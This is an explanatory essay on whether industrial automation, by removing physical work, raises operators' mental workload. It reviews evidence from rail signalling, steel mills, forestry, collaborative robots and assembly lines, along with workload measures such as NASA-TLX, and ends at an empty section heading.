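# Cognitive overload from automation: why removing physical strain can increase mental strain on operators in complex industrial systems

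## The claim and the terms it uses

Machines now do much of the lifting, carrying and hand control that people once did in industry. This leaves less physical work, but researchers in ergonomics, the study of how to fit work to people, have long worried that the machines' operators may have more to watch and work out, and possibly too much when something goes badly wrong.

Railway signalling shows the change. A signaller decides which train may enter which section of track. In a mechanical signal box, that meant pulling heavy levers connected directly to the signals and the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other). Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, describe what followed in Britain. Push-button panels, introduced in the 1950s, moved the points and signals without any pulling. Screens followed in the 1980s and allowed the use of Automatic Route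 Setting, software that reads the timetable, sets a route for each train and settles conflicts at junctions. A signaller with this software spends much of the shift watching it and steps in when its choices are poor. All three kinds of box are still in use, but the mechanical ones are now few. Railway Technology, a trade publication, gives a count of more than 10,000 in 1948, 4,000 in 1970 and around 800 by 2012, a fall that happened partly because lines closed.

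Automation has clearly reduced signallers' physical work, but its effect on their mental work is harder to judge. In earlier qualitative research with signallers, Balfe and colleagues found that mental workload may have risen as physical workload fell, because signallers now had to think ahead and anticipate the software to control it. The software also did not reduce their workload when trains ran late or equipment failed. In the researchers' later experiment, however, signallers rated their workload lower the more automation they had.

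Papers on many other industries make similar claims. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) says that automation has reduced physical demands in many industries and increased cognitive ones. *Operators’ Load Monitoring and Management* (Kale, Rohács and Rohács, 2020) describes drivers, pilots, air traffic controllers and production managers moving from "active control" to "passive monitoring", where their load swings between too little and too much, particularly in emergencies. *Connected and Overburdened* (Santos, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 papers on factories with networked sensors, robots and data analysis, and concludes that the new demands may exceed what workers can handle.

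None of these works tests the claim. Diarra and colleagues mention it in the introduction to a review of ways to measure workload. Kale and colleagues were developing a system to monitor operators. Santos and colleagues drew a cause-and-effect diagram from papers they had chosen for linking the new factories to mental health. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, are more guarded. They say that recent technology has reduced physical load and changed the kind and amount of mental work, but they don't say whether that amount has gone up or down. They add that much of this technology was meant to reduce or regulate mental workload, so if the claim is right, some of it has had the opposite effect.

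### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Automation removes physical strain from operators.
2. The work left to people is mainly mental: watching, checking, diagnosing, deciding.
3. The demand of that work peaks in abnormal situations, when the plant or equipment leaves normal operation and people must intervene.
4. Operators are then less able to cope than they would have been if they had been in control all along.
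5. So their work overloads them when it matters most.

A reader can accept the first two steps and reject the rest, since many jobs are physically light, mainly mental and manageable. The peak in abnormal situations is not by itself evidence against automation either, because a broken-down train was also difficult for a signaller working in a lever box. The comparison in the fourth step makes this an argument about automation. It requires some idea of how the same person would have coped with the same event after a morning of manual control, which accident reports alone rarely provide.

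The argument also depends on how close peak demand comes to the limit of the operator's mental capacity, which the five steps leave out. Suppose a disruption used to take up 40% of a signaller's mental capacity and now takes up 70%. The signaller works harder but can still cope. The conclusion follows only if the peak is high enough, or the operator's ability low enough, for demand to exceed that limit.

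If mental strain rises after automation, the more likely cause is the work of supervising the system, or the larger area that one person now covers, and the lighter physical work just accompanies these changes. The common wording, "removing physical strain increases mental strain", wrongly suggests that the lighter work is the cause. A hoist removes strain from a worker's back and leaves almost nothing to supervise, whereas route-setting software needs someone to understand, predict and correct it. Balfe and colleagues list lower labour costs among the benefits that firms expect from automation, so equipment and staffing can easily change at the same time.

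### Demand and strain

Demand is what a job asks of anyone who does it, physically or mentally. Strain is the effect of that demand on a particular person at a particular time. Suppose a set of points fails at a busy junction at five in the afternoon. Any signaller on shift would face the same demand, with the same number of trains to hold and reroute and the same explanations to give by telephone. A signaller with twenty years at that junction may find the next half hour interesting, while a newly qualified one at the end of a run of night shifts may lose track of which train is where.

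The international standard, ISO 10075, uses other words for this pair. In ISO's *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* (2017), "mental stress" is the total of the outside influences that affect a person mentally, and "mental strain" is their immediate effect within that person, which depends on factors such as skill, fatigue, mood and ways of coping. The terms follow engineering usage, where a load puts stress on a beam and the beam shows strain. "Mental stress" in this sense is neutral, and even a crossword puzzle involves some. Because everyday English uses "stress" for the unpleasant feeling, "demand" is less likely to be misread as a word for the outside influences. The ISO term also covers slightly more than the demand of the task. Bartolomei, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating mental workload*, give noise, lighting, conflict at work and cultural standards as examples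 of what it includes.

Mental strain can have good effects, and ISO lists learning and the warming-up effect (a task takes less effort once a person has got going) alongside the harmful ones. Among the harmful effects, ISO separates mental fatigue, which calls for rest, from states that come from too little variety and pass quickly once the task or the surroundings change. One of these states is "reduced vigilance", which ISO illustrates with a person monitoring radar screens or instrument panels. This effect of screen-watching is close to boredom, so the overload in the five-step argument has to come from the jump in demand when the quiet ends.

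### Capacity, overload and underload

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on measuring workload from brain signals, traces the concept to the 1940s. ISO uses the term as a label for the whole field and does not give it a technical meaning. Longo and colleagues collected 68 definitions and found none that everybody accepts. They also noticed that most of the definitions don't allow for overload, because they describe workload as the portion of capacity in use, which cannot exceed the whole.

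A fraction deals with this, provided that it can go above one:

workload = demand ÷ capacity available

In an invented example, an alert control-room operator has a capacity of 100 units. Routine running demands 40, so workload is 40%. When a pump trips and other equipment follows, demand rises to 120 and workload to 120%. The operator is now in cognitive overload, where some tasks wait, some get dropped and some go wrong. Overload can also occur if demand rises only to 80 but hours of quiet watching have reduced the operator's capacity to 70. Workload is then 114%, whereas an alert colleague could have handled the same event at 80%.

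The third step of the argument, the peak in abnormal situations, involves the top of this fraction. The fourth step involves the bottom if capacity has shrunk. It can also involve the top, because an operator who has lost track of the process must first find out what state it is in, which adds work when demand is already high.

Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, describes the same limit in words. Below it, a worker has "residual capacity", which Wickens calls the ideal state because it leaves room to handle the unexpected. Beyond the limit, which some researchers call the "red line" of workload, performance breaks down. Wickens concedes that nobody can yet put demand on a single scale and mark the red line on it. The fraction is therefore a way to keep the argument clear, and no control-room instrument measures it.

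Underload is the state in which a task demands too little to keep a person alert. In *Automation and mental workload*, a briefing for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), the British rail accident inspector Mark Young says that attention degrades when demand is very low but not zero. The harm does not show until demand suddenly rises.

Young gives the example of a London Underground train that ran from Finchley Road to West Hampstead on 1 September 2018 with doors open at ten doorways and about 30 passengers on board, reaching 62 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The train drove itself between stations, while the operator watched, worked the doors and restarted the train at each stop. A door fault at Finchley Road interrupted a long stretch of this routine. Under time pressure, and probably unaware that doors were open, the operator bypassed the safety interlock and departed. Investigators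 pointed to the sudden rise in workload after possible underload, and to training that had not prepared operators for such a rise. The example fits the pattern well, but the investigators inferred the underload from the nature of the job, because nobody had measured the operator's state before the fault. Better training might have prevented the incident even with the same automation.

### One pool of capacity or several

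Capacity has so far appeared as a single quantity, roughly as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In his account, all tasks draw on a general pool of mental effort, so when one task takes more, less remains for the others. But a single pool doesn't explain why some pairs of tasks interfere with each other far more than their difficulty would suggest, while others hardly interfere at all. Wickens compared more than 50 studies of people doing two tasks at once and found that when the tasks used different mental structures, making one harder sometimes didn't impair performance on the other.

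From this Wickens built multiple resource theory, in which people have several partly separate pools. The divisions run along four lines:

- **Stage.** Perceiving and thinking share resources, and choosing and carrying out a response uses others.
- **Code.** Spatial material, such as a track diagram, uses different resources from words.
- **Sense.** Seeing and hearing are partly separate.
- **Type of vision.** Reading text or symbols needs sharp central vision, while keeping one's bearings while walking or steering relies on the whole visual field.

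Tasks that use different senses can still compete. For example, listening to a colleague competes with reading a message because both involve perception and language.

The theory includes a simple scoring rule for predicting how much two tasks will interfere with each other. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic for the person, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets one more point for each of the four dimensions on which both tasks need the same resource. The total runs from 0 to 8, and a higher total predicts more interference.

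Here is an invented case. An operator is diagnosing a fault from a written alarm list, which is difficult (2). At the same time the operator does one of three other things:

| Second task | Difficulty points for both tasks | Shared resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a familiar lever by feel | 2 + 0 | none | 2 |
| Listening to a colleague's spoken report | 2 + 1 | stage, code | 5 |
| Reading a second list of messages | 2 + 1 | stage, code, sense, type of vision | 7 |

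On this scoring, a practised physical action barely interferes with diagnosis, so removing it relieves the body but frees little of the capacity that diagnosis needs. Replacing it with one more thing to read adds to the demand on that same capacity. The theory thus offers a reason why physical and mental load need not trade off one for one. Designers can also apply it, since a spoken message may interfere less with diagnosis than another line of text.

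The evidence for the model is respectable but limited. Wickens reports a driving-simulator test with nine combinations of road difficulty and display type. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards and 92% of the variation in how well they did a second task inside the car. It failed to predict how well they kept their lane, partly because drivers put lane-keeping ahead of everything else. Wickens also says that the model can rank one arrangement against another but cannot show that either is safe. The separate pools matter mainly when several tasks together exceed capacity. Below that point, or with one very hard task, a single pool describes capacity well enough.

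### Three meanings of "mental load rises"

Writers on automation often say that mental load has increased but don't specify whether they mean the share of the work that is mental, the average mental load over a shift, or the peak load.

The share can rise with no change at all in the mental work. In this invented example, automation takes away two thirds of the physical load and leaves the mental load alone:

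| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical load | 60 | 20 |
| Mental load | 30 | 30 |
| Mental load as a share of the total | 33% | 60% |

Someone who described this job as having become mostly mental would be correct. Someone who inferred that it had become mentally harder would be wrong. (The example also assumes that physical and mental load have a common unit, which they do not. Real estimates of the share have to use something like hours spent on each kind of task.)

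Average and peak mental load can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a signaller with a mental capacity of 100 works an eight-hour shift with one disrupted hour. Under manual control, the load is 50 in the seven ordinary hours and 70 in the disrupted one, an average of 52.5. Under automation, it is 30 in the ordinary hours and 110 in the disrupted one, an average of 40. A manager could correctly report that average load had fallen by about a quarter, and the signaller could correctly reply that the disrupted hour now demanded more than they could handle.

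Human-factors researchers use the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that helps when workload is already low and becomes a burden when workload is high. Young's briefing for ERA gives the example of airliners, where highly automated cruise flight can leave pilots with too little to do, while take-off and landing can overload them. Take-off and landing are routine, so workload can peak without an emergency.

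The conclusion of the five-step argument requires only that the peak rises or that the operator becomes less able to meet it. It can therefore hold even if the average falls, and a higher mental share does not support it. A good description of tasks before and after automation can establish the share, and measurements on ordinary shifts can establish the average. The peak is harder to measure because serious disruptions are rare and handing out questionnaires during one is impractical, so much of the evidence has to come from simulators.

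### How researchers measure workload

The most familiar tool is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. On the performance scale, a high number means the person thinks they did badly. Bartolomei and colleagues describe the original way of combining the scores. Each person first compares the scales in pairs and picks the one that matters more to workload, and those choices are used to weight the scores. Many researchers skip the weighting and take the plain average.

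An invented case shows what a single total can conceal. An operator rates the same job before and after automation:

| Scale | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 40 | 65 | +25 |
| Physical demand | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Performance | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Effort | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Frustration | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| **Plain average** | **50** | **45** | **−5** |

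Mental demand rises by 25, but the total falls by 5 because the drop in physical demand outweighs the other changes. The totals alone would make automation look like a success.

Weights can reverse the result. The six scales form fifteen pairs, and each scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it. If the operator always picks mental demand, ranks time pressure next, then effort, performance and frustration, and never picks physical demand, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Weighting the same ratings this way gives a score of 46 before automation and about 53 after it. For a job that has lost its physical part, the separate scales are far more useful than either total.

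High NASA-TLX scores are also ambiguous. According to Bartolomei and colleagues, scores rise with monotony and reduced vigilance as well as with difficulty, so a high total from a control room may come from too much work or from a long, dull shift. People also fill in the form afterwards, from memory, and Diarra and colleagues warn of self-report biases such as giving the answer that looks good.

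Another way to measure workload is to give people a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. The less capacity the main job leaves them, the more slowly they respond and the more tones they miss. This method can detect a change in workload even when performance on the main job still looks perfect, as it often does when a skilled person tries harder. Bartolomei and colleagues rate the method as highly sensitive but also highly intrusive, because it pulls attention away from the main task. That distraction is a nuisance in a simulator but could be dangerous in a working chemical plant.

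Physical signals can indicate workload without interrupting the operator. Diarra and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of people in real or nearly real working conditions, about a third of them in industry. The common signals were heart rate and the variation in time between beats, eye movements and pupil size, skin conductance, and electrical activity in the brain. Pupils tend to widen as workload rises. In air traffic controllers, slow "theta" waves at the front of the brain grew stronger under higher workload and "alpha" waves further back grew weaker. Other signals were less consistent. For example, under high workload, surgeons fixed their gaze on fewer points and forklift drivers on more.

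Heart rate is a particularly poor measure for testing the claim about automation. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices*, a research review, warns that physical activity can produce a false sign of mental workload or hide a real one, and gives the example of squatting, which raised heart rate. A signaller who stops pulling levers will very likely have a lower heart rate, whatever happens to their mental workload. Diarra and colleagues also describe a study of 28 workers in the machine-processing industry that classed 70 to 100 beats a minute as low workload and 100 to 125 as moderate. Such broad bands would probably put a seated controller in the low group on almost any day, even when their mental workload was high.

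### How far the measures agree

The results from these tools often do not rise and fall together, which suggests that the tools do not all measure one thing. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues had 150 people carry out four monitoring scenarios in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. They recorded brain waves, heart activity, blood flow to the brain, oxygen levels in the brain and eye movements, and collected ratings. Each measure was reliable on its own, and several responded to the difference between scenarios, but the researchers found no general workload factor behind them all.

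Ratings are also a weak guide to performance. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) lists ten comparisons between overall NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks. Higher workload went with poorer performance in only four, and the strongest correlation was −0.35. The link should have been clearest in these comparisons, because they mostly involved tasks that other evidence had shown to strain attention. A weak link is less surprising on easy tasks, which people can find tiring and still do without mistakes, and on absorbing ones, where effort and performance can rise together. The paper also summarises four simulator studies, one of them on nuclear plant control. Harder conditions raised the ratings and changed some bodily signal in all four, but different signals changed in each setting.

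More recently, *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* reported correlations between skin conductance and workload ratings that ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, none of them statistically significant.

Workload ratings have repeatedly identified poor displays and dangerous levels of demand, and Matthews, De Winter and Hancock accept that they are useful in practice, so disagreement among measures does not show that workload is a fiction. The measures may also agree better when researchers follow the same person through easier and harder conditions than when they compare different people. That would help in testing claims about automation, because the most informative design compares the same operators doing the same job with more and less automation. Still, a finding that "workload rose" is incomplete unless it names the measure, and a fall in heart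 rate or in the NASA-TLX total is especially poor evidence of mental relief when a job has just become physically lighter.

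## Physical and mental strain in the same job, before and after machines

The first step of the argument is that automation removes physical strain from operators. A machine that carries logs down a mountainside clearly saves somebody the effort of dragging them, but its wider effect is harder to predict. The worker may spend the saved time on other physical work, or the machine may bring more logs than before, which a colleague further along may have to cut up by hand. A fair test therefore has to cover both physical and mental strain in the same job, and preferably in the jobs next to it as well.

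### Pipe mills and engine plants in the 1950s

In 1949, a division of US Steel opened the country's first continuous mill for seamless pipe at a steelworks in Lorain, Ohio. Charles Walker interviewed the mill's crews over three years for an early account, *Toward the Automatic Factory* (1957). According to Chester's review of the book, *Has the Machine Outstripped Us?* (1958), nine men made four times as much pipe as 25 men had made before, or about eleven times as much per man. The encyclopedia article *Automation* puts the old crew at 20, which would make it about nine times as much.

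The mill was only partly automatic. The nine men stood at key points along the line, controlled the flow of pipe and watched for hitches and breakdowns, but they no longer worked on the pipe itself. According to Chester, they had come home from the old mill physically tired, but now came home worn out by "nervous fatigue".

This is the claim about automation in its simplest form, and one strength of the comparison is that the men described both mills from their own experience. However, it rests on what they told an interviewer, not on any measurement of strain. Chester was also writing for a socialist magazine and used the review to argue that workers should control production. A bigger problem is that the equipment, crew size and output all changed at Lorain, and management kept raising production during Walker's interviews. Nine men responsible for that much pipe might well have felt tense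 with any equipment, and a larger crew with a lower target might have felt much less tense in the same mill.

The car industry automated in a similar way. Edgar Weinberg's *A Review of Automatic Technology* (1955), an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, credits the word "automation" to D. S. Harder of Ford, who used it for the automatic handling of parts between machines. In an engine plant, powered conveyors carried each engine block through a fixed sequence of drilling and boring machines, while other devices turned, positioned and unloaded it. Workers did little by hand except change worn tools and make repairs.

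Factories had a lot of materials handling for automation to remove. Weinberg cites a large manufacturer of electrical equipment where moving materials took up 26.8% of all productive working hours in 1948, almost as much as assembly. But some of the jobs that automation replaced were already dull. Weinberg notes that in the mass production of the 1920s, machines had already set workers' pace and made their jobs more monotonous. A worker who moved from feeding a drill press to watching a line of drills may have exchanged one dull job for another that required less lifting.

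The socialist writer Kidron offered an explanation for the tension in 1956. In a partly automated plant, he argued, the machine can run only as fast as the operator can react to its signals and dials, so a firm that wants more output has to demand more of the operator's attention, even though the operator hardly moves. Kidron called the result "perceptual fatigue" and retold a *New York Post* interview with Stanley Tylak, a 61-year-old who had spent 27 years as a job setter at Ford. The company moved Tylak from a foundry machine shop to a big automatic machine in its new engine plant, and the newspaper presented him as one of the workers who could not keep up. One interview cannot show how common this was, and Tylak's age and the sudden change of job may have mattered as much as the machine. Kidron's explanation can still be tested, because it implies that mental strain should fall if the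 firm runs the equipment more slowly.

### Forestry, where machines came in two steps

Logging has gone through the same change over a longer period. Steam-powered winches reached the forests in the late 1800s, and machines have since taken over much of the felling and hauling. *Quantitative and qualitative workload assessment in steep terrain forest operations* (2022) describes how mechanization reduced physical effort but increased mental demands. Operators of modern forestry machines have to work the controls intensively, and long stretches of repetitive work can be boring and frustrating.

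Crews also became smaller. Firms can often replace the operator's assistant with a machine, but the machine cannot exercise judgement, so the operator has to make the assistant's decisions as well. In this account, some of the extra mental load comes from the equipment and some from losing a colleague. The paper takes this history from earlier research. Its own experiment tested the next step, automating part of a job that machines had already made physically easier.

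The experiment took place in the Italian Alps with a cable yarder, a machine that hauls logs on steep ground. A cable runs from a tower up the slope, and a carriage travels along it with the logs hanging below. The work involves three jobs:

- **Felling.** One man on the slope cuts down trees with a chainsaw and attaches them to the carriage.
- **Winch operation.** A second man at the bottom controls the carriage and unhooks the load when it arrives.
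- **Log cutting.** A third man trims the trees and cuts them to length with a chainsaw, then stacks the logs with a loader.

With manual control, the winch operator used joysticks to steer the carriage to the unloading point, sometimes when it was far away and hard to see. He also had to stay in radio contact with the feller over the noise of a large diesel engine. With automatic control, the carriage travelled along a programmed path and stopped by itself, and the operator pressed a button to allow unloading.

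Five men aged 22 to 49 took turns at the three jobs over eight days, and the crew used both kinds of control each day. The men filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each shift and wore heart monitors throughout. The researchers used average heart rate as a sign of physical workload and variation in the time between heartbeats as a sign of mental workload. This variation tends to shrink as mental load rises.

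Automation lowered the winch operator's mental load on both measures. The time between heartbeats varied by about 8 milliseconds more than under manual control. The operator's average workload rating fell from about 6.3 out of 10 with manual control to 4.3 with automation, and the difference was statistically significant for this job but not for the other two. The operator's ratings of mental demand, physical demand and frustration all fell. Average heart rate did not change significantly in any of the jobs, which is unsurprising because steering with a joystick takes hardly any physical effort.

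So the second step of automation did lower mental load again, at least for the man whose task it took over. This is probably because steering a distant carriage, unlike pulling a familiar lever, needs continuous attention, so automating it frees mental capacity as well as the hands. The automation was also very simple. The carriage followed a fixed route, so the operator did not have to predict or correct its behaviour, whereas a signaller using route-setting software does.

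The log cutter fared less well, according to the researchers, because logs now arrived faster. They conclude that automation moved strain from the winch operator to the log cutter, but their figures support this only weakly. They report a drop of about 6 milliseconds in the log cutter's heartbeat variation under automation, which appears to be a comparison with the winch operator under automation. The log cutter's variation was already about 4 milliseconds lower than the winch operator's under manual control, so automation accounts for only about 2 milliseconds of the gap. The log cutter's workload ratings did not change significantly either.

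The researchers had expected the faster flow of logs to increase the log cutter's physical workload too. It didn't, because the winch operator used the time automation freed while the carriage was travelling to help with the cutting. The researchers suggest that a firm could instead buy a machine to process the logs and give both jobs to one person, though they say someone would first have to check whether doing two jobs at once cancelled out the mental relief.

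Five men are too few to settle much, and the researchers advise caution. The men also knew which system they were using. Variation between heartbeats responds to physical effort and alarm as well as mental load, so it is not a pure measure of mental load. The researchers stopped collecting data in bad weather partly because slips and falls would have distorted the data. The winch operator's result is more convincing than the log cutter's because the ratings and the heart data agree.

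### Sharing a bench with a robot

Collaborative robots, which work beside people without a safety fence, should be a good test of the first premise. They can take over heavy, repetitive or awkward parts of a job, but the person doing the rest then has to coordinate with the robot, notice its mistakes and sometimes wait for it.

Most experiments in this field measure mental workload in detail but barely measure physical workload. Pereira, Sigcha and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration*, reviewed 25 studies that measured mental workload with physiological signals. More than half had 13 participants or fewer. Only four recorded muscle activity or spinal movement, and those four had 2, 10, 15 and 16 participants. Many others used the NASA-TLX, but it has only one rating of physical demand, which is a weak basis for comparing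 physical and mental strain.

Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, tracked physical and mental strain in the same people. Sixteen adults (average age 23) built wooden wall panels in a laboratory set up to resemble a factory for prefabricated buildings. Each worked for an hour alone and an hour with a robot arm, resting for half an hour after each session. Half started with the robot.

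The robot placed two of the six timbers in a frame and drove about a third of the screws, and participants did the rest. In every six-minute cycle, they spent two minutes searching a screen for a small cross and four minutes building. While building, they had to count down aloud in sevens from a three-digit number, giving a new answer every 12 seconds. The researchers used the counting to imitate mental work such as keeping track of dimensions. Every six minutes, participants rated their mental effort from 0 to 150 and their physical exertion from 6 to 20.

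Mental effort rose 0.069 points a minute faster with the robot. This adds up to about 4 points after an hour, which is small on a scale of 150. Having already done one session had a larger effect. In the second hour, with or without the robot, mental effort started about 10 points lower but rose 0.21 points a minute faster.

The statistical support for the robot's effect is also modest. Adding the robot to the model improved its fit by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.039), but of two standard scores that weigh fit against complexity, one improved slightly and the other got worse. The result also concerns how quickly mental effort rose, so effort could still have been lower with the robot for part of the hour if it started lower.

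Wang and colleagues could not identify any effect of the robot on physical exertion. People differed so much in how tiring they found the work that the models with a robot effect gave unstable estimates. The robot may still have brought some physical relief, but it took over only part of the work, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest benefit. On its face, though, the experiment found a possible increase in mental strain without the expected physical relief.

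The two kinds of strain also rose together as the hour went on. In curves fitted to everyone's ratings, physical exertion climbed from about 7.6 to 10.7 and mental effort from about 40 to 56. Both then fell quickly during rest, following the curve

strain after t minutes = a + b × e^(−kt)

where a is the level that strain settles at, b is how far above that level it starts, and k is the speed of recovery. The fitted k was about 0.19 a minute for physical exertion and 0.21 for mental effort. At those rates, half of the excess strain disappears in about three and a half minutes, so even short pauses may be valuable. If automation removes the waiting time between tasks, it can remove a chance to recover, even when each task has become easier. These rates come from young people who sat and did nothing during the break, and physical recovery was slower after the second hour than after the first.

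*Advanced workstations and collaborative robots* (2023) analysed data from 11 of the 15 industrial workers it recruited, all aged 50 or over. The workers assembled parts at an adjustable bench with good lighting, on-screen instructions and a robot that handed them a plate. They did the job four times on its own and four times while counting down from 800 in sevens.

The counting made them slower and more error-prone, although they still liked the workstation and the robot. Their eye movements only partly reflected the extra mental demand. The paper cites earlier research in which robots took over awkward assembly steps and relieved workers' hands and wrists, so such a bench may well be easier on the body. But everyone in this experiment worked with the robot, and mental arithmetic would probably cause mistakes at an ordinary bench too. The result does show that a second mental task slows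 people down and causes errors even at a comfortable, well-equipped workstation.

### Faults, speed and distance

A robot that works as expected needs less attention than one that keeps making mistakes. In *GAZELOAD*, Karbouj, Gaaloul and Krüger (2026) used this difference to create three levels of mental load for a set of eye-tracking recordings. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 34 worked with two robots on two benches. At the easiest level, they watched one robot assemble parts without errors and fitted parts precisely for the other. At the middle level, both robots made planned mistakes, such as putting a part in the wrong place, and participants had to notice, diagnose and correct them. At the hardest level, faults on the two benches overlapped, and participants had to move back and forth between them.

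The experiment was meant to supply data for software that estimates workload, not to compare work with and without robots. But its design shows how the same machine can create very different jobs. A person mostly watches a reliable robot but has to troubleshoot an unreliable one, and two unreliable robots also require more walking. Mental demand and physical activity therefore rose together at the hardest level. The researchers added overlapping faults and movement between benches at the same stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

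A robot's speed and its distance from the worker could also affect both physical and mental strain. A fast arm close to the worker may reduce waiting but require more watching, while a slow or distant one may make the worker wait or walk. Pereira and colleagues point out that the international safety standards for these robots limit force, speed and closeness to prevent injuries, but do not address mental workload. A robot that meets these physical limits can therefore still be mentally tiring to work beside.

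### When the machine sets the pace

Physical strain can also stay high after a job is mechanized. On a moving assembly line, the line carries the product, but people still do the lifting, reaching and fastening. For *Cognitive Ergonomics of Assembly Work from a Job Demands–Resources Perspective*, Wollter Bergman, Berlin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 50 assembly workers at two vehicle makers and a parts manufacturer in Sweden. Nearly all of them worked on lines that allowed about one and a half to seven minutes per product.

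The workers described assembly as much more physically than mentally straining, with heavy or repetitive work that led to fatigue and injuries over time. Most experienced workers found the job mentally manageable. The workers kept returning to physical strain even though the researchers asked mainly about mental load, which makes their emphasis more convincing. However, these are still the opinions of workers whom the companies chose for interview.

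The mental strain they did report came largely from time pressure. Many stations had a visible countdown to the next product, which new workers in particular found stressful and distracting. An unusual version of a vehicle or a stoppage elsewhere on the line could use up the time. One assembler said that "the mistakes come" when a person falls behind, because they start throwing in screws and washers without checking which way round they go. Another disliked having to measure beams and do calculations during the countdown, with the rest of the product still to build.

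Time pressure increases both physical and mental strain in these jobs. A faster line requires more movements per hour and leaves less time to think about each one. Slowing the line would relieve both strains. Kidron described a similar problem in partly automated plants, but assembly workers have to keep up physically as well as mentally.

Warehouses where robots bring shelves of goods to a stationary worker may have the same problem. The robots remove most of the walking, which can be a large part of a picker's physical work, but the worker still has to take each item from the shelf. In an invented example, a picker who walks between the shelves collects 80 items an hour, or 640 in an eight-hour shift. With robots, the walking stops and the target rises to 240 items an hour, or 1,920 a shift, so the picker's arms and shoulders make three times as many movements. Because the strain has moved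 from the legs to the arms and shoulders, a single rating of "physical demand" could rise or fall.

The picker's mental load could also rise or fall. The picker no longer has to find the right aisle, and a light or screen may show which item to take. But the picker now has 15 seconds for each item instead of 45, and the next shelf may already be there. Injuries could also shift from accidents while moving around the building towards strains from repeated reaching. The same robots would have very different effects at a firm that kept the old target.

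### When the two strains move apart

Whether physical and mental strain each rise or fall seems to depend mostly on which part of the job the machine takes over and how the firm uses the time saved.

| Change in the job | Physical strain | Mental strain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine does the handling, and a smaller crew watches for faults at higher output | Falls | Rises | Lorain pipe mill |
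| The machine takes over a control task that needed constant attention | Falls a little or stays the same | Falls | Winch operator on the cable yarder |
| The machine sets the pace for people who still work by hand | Stays high or rises | Rises with time pressure | Paced assembly line |
| A robot does part of a manual job beside a person | Unclear | May rise slightly | Wall-panel experiment |

Mental strain is most likely to rise as physical strain falls in the first kind of job, which is also the closest to the control rooms and process plants that the five-step argument is mainly about. However, the evidence for this here is the oldest and least exact. The cable yarder study used better measurements and found that mental strain fell, but it covered only five men and a carriage on a fixed route.

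Automation therefore removes physical strain most reliably for the person whose heavy task the machine takes over, and less reliably for people who have to keep up with the machine by hand. Even when physical strain falls, mental strain may not rise, depending on the work that remains, including how much of it is watching, diagnosing and deciding.

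## What is left for people to do

The argument's second step is that the work left to people is mainly mental. The best-known explanation of what is left and why is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mostly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

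According to Bainbridge, designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them and automate every task they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Nobody chose these tasks to suit people's abilities or to form a sensible job, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

The tasks left to people are also likely to be the harder ones. At a workshop of the US National Academies, Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people control drones, ranked tasks by how hard they are to automate. Practised skills are fairly straightforward to automate if the sensors are good. Tasks that depend on rules are harder, those that depend on knowledge are harder still, and expert judgement in uncertain conditions is the hardest. If designers automate the easiest tasks first, operators lose the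 routine adjustments and keep the difficult decisions.

Bainbridge also argues that losing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Routine control keeps operators in practice and up to date with the process, so without it they may be less prepared for a fault.

Staffing can also add to the mental strain. Suppose an operator's shift contains 54 easy tasks of 2 minutes each and 6 hard ones of 20 minutes each, or 228 minutes of work. Automating the easy tasks leaves 120 minutes. If the firm then gives the operator a second unit of the same kind, the total rises to 240 minutes. This is about the same as before, but all of the work is now hard, and two hard tasks are more likely to arrive together.

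Barry Strauch, a retired US transport accident investigator, found 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016. In a tribute that borrows its title, *Ironies of Automation*, he argues that the problems it raised remain unresolved. Citations don't make an argument correct, though, and Bainbridge relied largely on reasoning and on brief reports of other people's experiments.

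### Supervising a computer

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A computer controls the process from moment to moment, while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. In his short essay *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan lists the person's tasks as planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

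In a dairy, for example, an operator might plan the day's order of products, enter the temperature for each one and watch the readings while the computer heats and cools the milk. If a batch stays too cool, the operator has to work out whether the heater or the sensor has failed, and perhaps open a steam valve by hand. Afterwards they may remember which warning sign came first.

Almost all of this is mental work, as the second premise requires. The operator can plan and program at a comfortable pace before the run starts, but has to diagnose a fault while the milk is still flowing. Sheridan lists "erratic mental workload" among the ways automation can alienate people. The phrase describes how much the load varies, and the average could still be low.

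The premise that automation removes physical strain fits control rooms better than shop floors. In the automated engine plants of the 1950s, workers still changed worn tools and made repairs. People who tend machines today may also have to load material and clear jams, which takes physical effort as well as some thought.

### Which part of a task the machine does

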